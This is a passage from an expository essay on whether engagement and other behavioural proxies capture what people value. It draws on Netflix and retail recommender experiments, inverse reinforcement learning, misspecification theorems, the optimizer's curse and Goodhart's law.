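Here $\sigma_q$ is how much the options vary in the quality that everyone agrees on, $\kappa_q$ is how accurately the ranking measures that quality, and $\rho$ reflects how much of an option's value depends on personal fit. The gain is proportional to the square root of $\kappa_q$, so a ranking with $\kappa_q = .5$ still delivers 71% of the gain from a perfect one.

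More data then make up much of the rest, but only if the errors are random. If a single click has a reliability of .2, the average of 20 clicks with independent errors has a reliability of $20 \times .2 / (1 + 19 \times .2) \approx .83$, which gives 91% of the gain.

The formula also shows when a common ranking is not enough. As $\rho$ grows, people agree less about what is good, and personalised recommendations become more valuable. They also matter more when supply is limited. If a hundred people want a hundred flats, telling each person which flat suits them can raise average welfare, while telling everyone which flat is best only changes who gets it.

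Lastly, services can test their changes. Suppose a company tries a new ranking on a million subscribers and leaves another million with the old one. If the number of days each subscriber watches something has a standard deviation of half its average, chance will typically produce a difference of about 0.07% between the groups. A ranking that cut viewing days by 0.3% would be easy to detect, and the company could withdraw it. Dawes's clinicians never had such feedback. But a test can reveal only harm that affects something the company measures.

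The defence is weakest where a person can't refuse a recommendation without losing much. Uğurel and Yabe describe someone who follows a recommendation to a restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and wishes they had gone to the café nearby. The person can't get the petrol or the evening back. One of the two rules Uğurel and Yabe propose allows a suggestion only if its expected regret (their name for expected selection loss) is within a set tolerance. If no suggestion qualifies, the system makes none.

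### What personalised ranking adds at Netflix

If behaviour is a useful guide to individual taste, a service that uses it should do noticeably better than one that shows everyone the same popular titles. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated the difference from 35 days of viewing in February and March 2025 by about 2 million US subscribers, who had around 7,000 titles to choose from.

Netflix recommends titles to people who were likely to watch them anyway, so comparing recommended titles with others would not show how much the recommendation mattered. The researchers therefore built a model in which each subscriber chooses one title or nothing each day. A title's appeal depends on how well it fits the person's viewing history, plus a bonus if Netflix displays it prominently. To separate the bonus from taste, they used the variation in what Netflix shows that remains after accounting for what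 it knew about the person and the title. Some of this variation comes from Netflix's experiments.

In a randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, Netflix showed each group one category of title more often and other titles less often for five weeks. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of .86 with what they did watch.

The researchers then simulated three simpler ways of choosing recommendations. They measured engagement as the chance that a subscriber plays anything on a given day. They measured concentration as the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, which rises when fewer titles account for more of the viewing.

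| Replacement for Netflix's system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Even random recommendations would preserve 84% of the current system's engagement, partly because people can still search for what they want. Ranking by popularity recovers 4 of the remaining 16 points, and matrix factorisation, the kind of method Netflix used a decade earlier, recovers 12. Crude personalisation therefore provides three quarters of the current system's benefit over random ranking. This supports the view that rough proxies suffice, but most of that benefit is lost if the proxy is everyone's average taste.

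Displaying a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it, but that chance is small to begin with. Zielnicki and colleagues compared people to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users who don't see it recommended. Only 6.8% of the difference in viewing came from this general effect of display. Another 51.3% arose because the people Netflix chose were already more likely to watch the title, and 41.9% because the recommendation had a larger effect on them than it would on others.

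Moderately popular titles gained the most from this targeting. Big hits appeal to almost everyone, so it matters less who sees them, while the most obscure titles may have too small an audience to target well. Most of the authors worked at Netflix and had a financial stake in it, though their estimates had to match the results of an experiment.

In a second Netflix study, which was randomised throughout, Aridor and colleagues followed 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the period. Netflix had also tested each improvement separately.

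The improvements raised hours of viewing by 0.37%, the number of plays by 0.62%, and days with at least one play by 0.21%. Plays shifted from the most popular 5% of titles toward the rest of the top half, with little change for the bottom half. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender that has weak evidence about someone's taste recommends a popular title. Better algorithms need less evidence to recommend a moderately popular title instead. There is still too little data on the least popular titles, which suggests that people with rare tastes will be the last to benefit.

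### Simple methods against complex ones

In 2019 Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues raised the concern that newer recommendation algorithms achieve little more than traditional ones such as matrix factorisation. Zielnicki and colleagues present the 4% difference at Netflix as an answer, but it is only a partial one because they compared the current system with a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation. Some of the 4% may therefore reflect years of engineering work on the current system rather than a better kind of model. However, they also argue that their estimates are too low because people would probably trust the recommendations less if they got worse, and the simulation leaves this out.

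The 60-day experiment is a harder test of new methods because it compared them with the recommender Netflix was using when the test began. They increased days with a play by 0.21%, a small but measurable gain. If Netflix gained as much every two months, the total after ten years would be more than 12%, three times the estimated 4% gap between matrix factorisation and the current system. Gains from separate batches may overlap or fade, or the 4% estimate may be too low.

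The case for simple methods is stronger when data are scarce. Zielnicki and colleagues also built a version of their model that describes each title by tags from human reviewers and facts such as cast and genre, instead of learning the description from viewing. With the full sample, the version that learned from viewing better predicted what people switched to in the experiment, explaining 73% of the variance against 65% for the tag-based version. But it needed data from around 30% of the users, or roughly 600,000 people, to overtake the tag-based version. With 1% of the users, its score was nearly 60% lower than with the full sample.

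This limits the argument from plentiful data. A global streaming service can rely on behaviour alone, but a local library with 5,000 members might do better to pay someone to describe the books. Similarly, in the earlier comparison, fitted weights beat equal weights only when there were enough cases.

### Engagement, choice and welfare

Critics can accept all these figures and still object that watching more is not the same as being better off. Zielnicki and colleagues argue that engagement and variety go with satisfaction and with people keeping their subscriptions, but they agree that their study doesn't settle the question, and they make no precise claims about what personalisation is worth to users. A Spotify experiment by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, has the same limitation. It gave some of about 900,000 users podcast recommendations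 aimed solely at increasing podcast listening.

Aridor and colleagues also checked whether people finished and liked what they played, which is a little closer to measuring welfare. With the improved recommender, subscribers watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) and gave 0.57% more positive thumbs. But they also played more titles, and the share of plays watched that long and the share given a positive thumb both fell slightly. People tend to like each additional title less, so the fall may come from viewing added to what they would have watched anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the titles that replaced people's usual choices were better or worse. The improvements therefore helped people find more things they liked but did not clearly make the average choice better.

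The best evidence on welfare comes from shopping, where people pay for what they choose. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) studies a large randomised experiment at an online retailer, which Zielnicki and colleagues identify as Wayfair. Some shoppers saw products in a personalised order, while the others all saw the same bestseller ranking. Personalisation led people to search and buy more.

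More purchases would not prove that shoppers found better products, because recommendations can also help by making a site easier to navigate or giving people more information, as Wan, Kumar and Li (2023) point out in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products*. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how people search and used it to estimate consumer surplus, which is roughly what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus what it costs. They also used the model to infer the retailer's goals. The ranking gave some weight to profit, but they report a substantial rise in consumer surplus.

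Revenue and consumer welfare need not conflict. Greminger (2021) shows that a ranking can raise both by helping more visitors find something to buy, provided a better position helps some products more than others. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that retailers may also put consumers first to keep them as customers.

The gains at the retailer were uneven, according to Uğurel and Yabe's summary of the experiment. This would be expected if tastes differ, since a shopper who likes the bestsellers has little to gain from a personal list. Some people may even lose while the average rises. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) analyses a shopping assistant that correctly ranks products by their true value to each consumer. Some consumers in the model still end up worse off, because the shortlist changes which features stand out when they compare products and leads them to buy something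 less suitable.

Whether personalisation benefits consumers can also depend on how sellers set prices. Kaye finds that personalised hotel rankings raise consumer surplus as long as hotels don't adjust their prices. But sellers may well adjust them. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* finds that personalised rankings can lead pricing algorithms to charge more, because a lower price does less to move a product up the list.

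Even the surplus estimates depend on choices, since they infer what a product is worth to someone from what that person looks at and buys. A purchase is more informative than a click, because a shopper who pays for a sofa has usually thought about it. But it is still a different kind of evidence from audits that ask people what they want to see, or from measures chosen because they predict satisfaction months later. If a shopper buys a sofa on impulse and regrets it when it arrives, the estimates still count the purchase as a gain.

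## The case that behaviour cannot stand in for what people value

Critics of behavioural proxies argue that choices reflect habit, ignorance and temptation as well as what people want, as when someone buys a sofa on impulse. A model can therefore predict nearly everything a person does and still be wrong about what the person wants.

### How a program infers values from choices

The argument is easiest to follow in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each action a number, and the program searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse methods start with the behaviour and search for a reward function that would explain it, which then serves as an estimate of the person's true values, $U$.

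The program needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. The most common one is that people tend to choose what is best for them but sometimes slip at random. If $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose well, the chance that they choose option $a$ is

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta U(a)}.$$

When $\beta$ is zero, every option is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the person almost always picks the best one. With two options, the formula turns the frequency of each choice into a difference in value:

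$$U(a) - U(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and Anna picks a thriller over a comedy on 88% of evenings, the thriller is worth $\ln(.88/.12) \approx 2$ units more to her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that much research on recommender systems makes a similar assumption, that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding.

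The formula treats every poor choice as a random slip. If people's errors are systematic, the program's model is misspecified, meaning that none of the explanations it includes is the true one. The program will then treat the errors as preferences.

### Good predictions from the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health effects, or convinced that he would relapse. A program that assumes Bob values smoking will predict his behaviour correctly in almost any situation, including ones that never arise. But Bob may not value smoking at all, and anyone trying to help him would avoid offering him cigarettes at random moments. People can tell an addiction from a pleasure because they have some experience of both, and that experience is hard to write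 into a formula.

In the second case, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The reward for finishing shrinks very slightly with each day of delay, so a rational person would do the task on the first day or never. A program that assumes Alice is rational apart from random slips therefore lowers its estimate of how much she values finishing each day she waits. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she does the task on the ninth day, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the whole sequence fits the program's assumptions only if her choices are mostly random.

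A better explanation is that Alice gives too little weight to anything that isn't immediate. Psychologists often model this as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. Suppose $k = 1$ and finishing the paper will bring a reward of 10 on day ten, whenever she writes it. Each morning, the effort of writing it counts as 1 if she does it that day but only ½ if she leaves it until the next, so she plans to do it tomorrow. On the ninth day she can't put it off any longer. The reward is now a day away and feels like 5, so she gets to work. When Steinhardt and Evans let a program explain Alice's behaviour this way, it never assigned a high probability to her not caring, but they had to specify the kind of mistake themselves.

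The last case is a person who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program based on the assumption that she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program based on her actual goal could score 100%, but if it gets just two days wrong, it scores 98%. An engineer who chose the more accurate program would wrongly conclude that she likes boring work. The mistake would show only when circumstances changed. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the first program would predict that she would ignore it, and an assistant that relied on that program might find her more boring work.

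Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable, but not certain, that a program with the right theory would also get the details right, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. In language modelling, for example, programs that took account of the tree structure of grammar were worse at predicting the next word than programs that ignored it.

Online records make the problem worse because they leave out much of what explains a choice. A company's logs may show that a student reads course notes most evenings, but not that she passed the exam and got an internship. Similarly, if a man walks to a café and finds it closed, a program that assumes he knew the opening hours will infer that he wanted a walk.

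### Why complete data would not settle it

Even with a complete record of behaviour, working out what a person wants is a wide open problem, according to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He imagines having a table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, and unlimited computing power to analyse it. He calls inferring the person's wants from this table the "easy goal inference problem".

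The table predicts Anna's choices perfectly, but a system that only follows it will give her the choices she would have made anyway. To improve on them, the system has to distinguish her mistakes from her other choices. Predictive accuracy can't help with this, because any theory of her mistakes can fit the table if it is paired with a suitable theory of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) put this mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Let $\pi$ be everything the person would do, and let $R$ be a reward function. A planner $p$ is whatever process leads from wants to actions, biases included. An explanation of the behaviour is a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This can be proved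 in one line by letting $p$ be a process that produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants.

Suppose Anna watches a thriller every evening. At least three explanations fit.

| What Anna wants | How she chooses | What the service should do |
|---|---|---|
| To watch thrillers | She picks what she wants most | Show her thrillers |
| Nothing in particular | She picks thrillers regardless of what she wants | Anything, since it makes no difference to her |
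| To avoid thrillers | She picks what she wants least | Hide the thrillers |

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and found that the rule doesn't help. Applying $p$ to $R$ produces Anna's behaviour, so every explanation contains that behaviour and can't be much shorter than a description of it. The second row of the table is that description plus a short instruction to ignore her wants, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The third row adds two minus signs to the first, one on her wants and one on the way she chooses, so it is hardly longer than the first.

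"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" also argues that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the account would have to include the size of each shift. This claim about complexity is only a conjecture. The results also depend on the choice of a "reasonable" programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

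If the theorem is right, inferring what people want from their behaviour requires an assumption about what they want or what mistakes they make, and observing more behaviour cannot supply it. Without such an assumption, whatever a system does, some reward function fits the behaviour and makes the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss. Asking Bob whether he wants to smoke does not entirely avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour, and using it means assuming that he is sincere and knows what he wants.

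This is less alarming in practice than it sounds. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some of the assumptions needed to infer values from behaviour. A film service can safely assume that Anna doesn't hate everything she watches. The harder cases are people like Bob, for whom the usual assumption that people like what they choose is plausible but wrong.

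### How longer sessions can lower welfare

Feeds that people scroll through for hours may produce many cases like Bob's. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have hoped the host would take them away.

Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's welfare. A session has two phases.

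1. At first, each item is worth $v$ on average to the reflective self, while the best alternative use of the time is worth $W$. After each item the reflective self stays interested with probability $q$, so this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, with a net gain of $v - W$ from each.
2. Once the reflective self has had enough, the impulsive self may keep going. Each item draws it on to another with probability $p$, which adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average. They are worth nothing to the reflective self, so each one costs $W$.

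The average session length $T$ and the average welfare $S$ are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Suppose Anna scrolls through short videos, with $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Lasting interest $q$ | Pull of the next item $p$ | Average session, in items | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| .90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| .90 | .50 | 11 | 9 |
| .90 | .80 | 14 | 6 |
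| .90 | .90 | 19 | 1 |
| .90 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| .95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last two rows have the same average session length, but Anna gains 20 in one and nothing in the other. A company that knows only how long people stay can't tell the two cases apart. If it tested each increase in $p$ against the previous version, every test would look like a success until $p$ passed 10/11. Anna would then expect to lose from each visit and stop coming. This could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

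The company in the model tries to maximise its users' welfare but fails because it treats time spent as a measure of welfare.

Longer sessions can also be good for people, because content that is hard to put down is often better. Suppose $v$ rises with $p$, so that $v = 2 + p$. As $p$ rises to .68, Anna's sessions lengthen from 10 items to about 12, and her welfare increases from 10 to about 14.7. Her welfare then falls as her sessions get longer, reaching zero at nearly 30 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare only until her sessions reach about 12 items.

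The formulas can't show where real feeds fall within this range, though surveys of users about their feeds give some indication. The reflective self may also not always be right. For example, someone may feel guilty about an evening of silly videos that did them good.

### How much a wrong model of people matters

Every model of human behaviour is wrong somewhere, so behavioural proxies are easier to defend if small errors in the model lead to only small errors about what people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that whether this holds depends on the kind of error.

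In tasks where actions vary continuously, such as steering, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to what the program assumes in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred values can be more than half the largest possible. If values can vary without limit, so can the error. But the proof requires a very peculiar bias, as though the person behaved just as the program assumed except when it was collecting data.

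The good news requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if a change in the rewards has put someone off an option, more of the same change must not win them back. For example, if Anna already prefers chocolate to vanilla, improving the chocolate should never make her switch to vanilla. Write $\theta^*$ for the numbers that describe what a person wants and $\tilde\theta$ for the program's estimate. Let $D$ measure how far the person's behaviour differs, on average, from what the program would expect of someone with those wants. Then

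$$\text{average of } \|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $c$ is larger when the condition holds more strongly. The squared error therefore grows at most linearly with $D$. The error itself follows the square root, so halving its limit requires a model four times as close to real behaviour.

Hong and colleagues also give upper limits on $D$ for particular biases, including short-sightedness, but these limits can be very loose. Suppose there are five possible actions, each with a reward of at most 1. If the person discounts the next step's reward by 20% and the program uses 10%, the limit on $D$ is 50. With $D$ that high, the person could regularly do things to which the program assigns almost no probability.

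The experiments were more encouraging than the theory.

- In three small grid worlds, a simulated person headed for a goal whose value the program had to infer. There were lava traps along the way and a smaller prize to settle for. Moves went astray 30% of the time, and the simulated person either underestimated this risk or was short-sighted.
- In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the program had to infer where the landing pad was. The simulated players either underestimated the engine power they needed or were still learning the game.
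- Ten real people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

In each case, small errors in the model of behaviour led to small errors in the inferred goal, and for the human players the estimate improved steadily as the model came closer to how they really played. Hong and colleagues also cite a finding by Chan and colleagues that a program that correctly models a person's kind of irrationality can learn more from that person than from a perfect player.

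This is good evidence for simple physical tasks. But the program had only one number to infer, the experimenters already knew the answer, and the players' mistakes came from clumsiness rather than temptation. Hong and colleagues also present a simple navigation problem that violates their condition. The guarantee is also of limited use for recommenders, because $D$ compares what Bob does with what the program would predict from his true values, so nobody can calculate it without already knowing those values.

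Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling all of someone's rewards changes the numbers a lot but does not change how they rank the options. If the rewards are all tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes the numbers but reverses the ranking. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two reward functions rank all possible courses of action the same way. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), had classified inferred rewards only as equivalent to the true ones or not.

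With this measure, the result is much more pessimistic. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour changes continuously with rewards, as it does in the standard models of noisy choice, two reward functions can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce almost identical behaviour. For example, with $\beta = 1$, someone who values a thriller at 0.01 more than a comedy will choose the thriller 50.25% of the time, while someone with the opposite taste will choose it 49.75%. These rates are so close that a tiny error in the model of choice is enough to confuse the two people.

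In the example, choosing the wrong film loses only 0.01, which any viewer could tolerate. The theorem is more worrying when people choose almost evenly between options that differ greatly in value to them. For example, patients who know little about two treatments may pick each about half the time, even if one would suit them far better. The theorem shows that such confusions are possible but not how common they are, so it doesn't contradict the steady improvement Hong and colleagues saw in their experiments.

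A program can also be wrong about what someone was able to choose. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake can be catastrophic. If a service assumes that Anna considered all 7,000 titles when she saw only 25, it will count thousands of films she never noticed as ones she rejected.

### What language models infer from a person's choices

People increasingly let language models choose things for them, so it matters what these models infer from past choices. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even when that means a longer wait for an appointment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants to make informed decisions or that the patient likes family doctors. If it wrongly concludes that the patient likes family doctors, it may steer them away from a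 specialist who explains things well.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, turned this situation into a test.

1. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 past choices by one user. The user always prefers options that combine a certain value with a certain surface feature, such as avoiding harm in formal language over promoting justice in informal language.
2. The model then has to predict a new choice in which the combinations are reversed, so that avoiding harm now comes with informal language and justice with formal language.
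3. The score is the share of tests in which the model predicts that the user will follow the value.

Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta gave 104,725 usable answers, 30% of which matched the value. Individual models scored between 23% and 40%. Longer lists of past choices made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning lowered the score to 25%, possibly because the reasoning often focused on the surface features. Explicit instructions to follow the underlying value raised the score to only 33%.

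The value and the surface feature always occurred together in the past choices, so those choices fit both explanations equally well, just as Anna's thrillers fit all three rows of the earlier table. The 30% is therefore not an error rate. The benchmark shows which explanation the models' predictions follow when the evidence fits both, and they usually follow the surface feature. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, since in real life a value and a surface feature would sometimes occur separately, and that values don't always guide choices. The benchmark also has no comparable human score. Volunteers predicted 91% of the users' choices in a check of the materials, but the researchers had told them which value each user preferred.

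The 33% is harder to explain away, because the instructions in that version told the models which kind of explanation to prefer. The models could recognise a value when the researchers named it, so they seem to have trouble inferring it from the choices. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject an assumption shared by all these arguments, that a person has definite preferences and the problem is to find them. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they need to choose, so a preference may not exist until someone asks about it. Preferences also vary with the situation and change over time, sometimes because of the recommendations themselves. The standard theory of rational choice covers how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which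 ones are acceptable to pursue.

Critics of behavioural proxies also doubt that a single number can represent everything a person values. Suppose Anna can't decide between a job near her ageing parents and a more interesting one abroad. If she valued them equally, an extra £100 a year for either would make her prefer it, but it doesn't. Neither job is better for her, and they aren't equally good. In that case there is no true value $U$ that ranks all her options, so there is no definite selection loss from choosing one job over the other.

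Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards appropriate to their role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A film recommender might then follow the standards of a good librarian, who helps readers find books they will enjoy but doesn't press gambling memoirs on someone who is trying to quit. This deals with Bob more naturally than a better estimate of his reward function would. But a good librarian has to know what each reader likes, so the system would still need preferences as evidence, even if satisfying them was no longer its whole purpose. People may also disagree about the standards as much as about anything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad critical review and don't claim a decisive argument for any one part of it.

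The best reply is that most recommenders don't need a full theory of what people value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. Christiano agrees that a simple model of human error is approximately right in narrow enough domains, and says it has been good enough so far. He thinks it could work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city. Steinhardt and Evans say a simple model of people is reasonable for a task such as choosing one's favourite photos.

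Choosing a film for tonight seems narrow enough. Anna knows roughly what she is getting, and the consequences mostly end when the film does. A feed of short videos is harder to classify. Each choice of a clip is even narrower, but if Anna spends two hours a day on the feed, it also affects how much she sleeps and how often she sees her friends. A model that accurately predicts which clips she will choose may contain no information about either effect.

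## The case that an incomplete proxy fails when it is optimised hard

A score that ignores Anna's sleep may still be a fair guide to which of ten clips she would enjoy. The fourth view is that it becomes a worse guide as a system compares more clips, because the score's errors partly determine which clips reach the very top. How much worse it gets depends on the kind of error, and in the mildest case comparing more clips still helps.

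### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three films are equally good, and a service scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of one point. Any one score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three will be too high by 0.85 points on average. With ten such films, the highest score will be too high by 1.54 points on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

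Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. For the selected option $\hat a$ and the best option $a^*$,

$$V(\hat a) - U(\hat a) \;\ge\; V(\hat a) - U(a^*) \;\ge\; V(a^*) - U(a^*).$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than $a^*$, and the second because no option scores higher than $\hat a$. If the scores are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left-hand side averages zero or more.

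Disappointment can occur without selection loss. When the three films are equally good, the viewer can't choose wrongly, so the selection loss is zero however inflated the winning score is. A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the "curse" is over-optimism rather than bad decisions. If the films are worth −1, 0 and 1, the best film gets the highest score 73% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. (The original paper printed 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) Disappointment is also smaller when the options share some of their errors.

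In most real choices, the options differ in true value as well as in error. Suppose an option's score is $V = U + X$, where the true value $U$ and the error $X$ are independent standard normal variables. Error then accounts for half of the variance in the scores, so an option's expected true value is half its score.

| Options compared | Average top score | Average true value of that option | Average true value of the best option | Selection loss |
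|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

A viewer gets more than twice as much value from a service that compares 1,000 films as from one that compares ten. But the proxy's overestimate also doubles, from 1.09 to 2.29, and so does the selection loss. If the tolerance for selection loss is half a point, the proxy meets it with ten films but not with 1,000.

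Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and shrinking noisier estimates more. In the table, this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the choice unchanged. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a new film scores 3 based on a few ratings, with an error variance of 3, and an established film scores 2 with an error variance of 1/3. The correction multiplies each score by $1/(1 + \text{error variance})$, which gives 0.75 for the new film and 1.5 for the established one. Ben-Haim notes that the probability distributions the correction requires are difficult to know.

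### When errors can be extreme

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large, and an error above 5 standard deviations is about 110 times rarer than one above 4. But a hoax or many fake accounts can multiply a video's views a thousandfold. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

Suppose half of all films are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. A service considers only films that score at least $t$. The table gives the share of those films that are good under three kinds of error, each independent of the film's quality. The exponential error exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. The power-law error, which is heavy-tailed, exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ when $x$ is above 1.

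| Minimum score $t$ | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With power-law error, raising the minimum score to 2 helps a lot, but raising it further undoes nearly all the benefit. A bad film needs an error of 100 to score 100, while a good one needs 99, and these are almost equally likely. The highest scores are therefore almost no evidence of quality. The loss still never exceeds $2e$, but that guarantee is no help when $e$ has no practical limit.

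*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves similar results for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, the average true value of the selected options levels off as selection gets stricter. With power-law error, it rises and then falls back to the average of all options. In the power-law case, the paper estimates that if a proxy has a correlation of .99 with true value, selecting fewer than the top 14% may already be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of about .99995. No model in Dawes's table had a correlation above .97.

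*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that optimising a proxy hard can fail even when true value is unbounded. If the proxy's error is independent of true value and heavy-tailed, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually gives options no better than average. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, selecting for higher scores raises true value without limit.

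The outcome therefore depends on whether true value or the proxy's error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when true value has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the top scores. This could be true of books if a few change a reader's life and no scoring error is nearly as large. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score chatbot answers in place of human judges and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubt that the errors are independent of true value.

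Proxy errors can do more harm when they depend on true value than when they are independent of it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error is zero on average at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail for worse options. Stricter selection on the proxy then favours the worst options, and the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. A feed might come close to this if harmful posts had the most unpredictable engagement. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses Goodhart's law formally without assuming independence.

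### When the proxy leaves something out

The errors discussed so far have been random. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a score omits something that a person values. Its model makes five assumptions.

- A person values $L$ attributes of the world, and true value rises with each of them.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases.
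- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The score names fewer than $L$ attributes, rises with each one it names, and ignores the rest.
- A system keeps changing the world until the score is as high as it can get.

The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise the system could still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes.

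Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Two attributes are enough to show the pattern. Suppose Anna values enjoyment $E$ and sleep $R$ equally, so $U = E + R$. Her time and energy limit her to $E^2 + R^2 \le 100$, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The feed's score counts only enjoyment.

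| Enjoyment (the score) | Sleep | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the feed makes Anna better off, because she has plenty of sleep and little entertainment. Once her enjoyment passes 7.07, each gain in enjoyment is worth less to her than the sleep she loses for it. She loses 2.8 points of sleep for the last 0.4 points of enjoyment, and ends up worse off than she began. The score rises throughout, so one can't tell from it where to stop.

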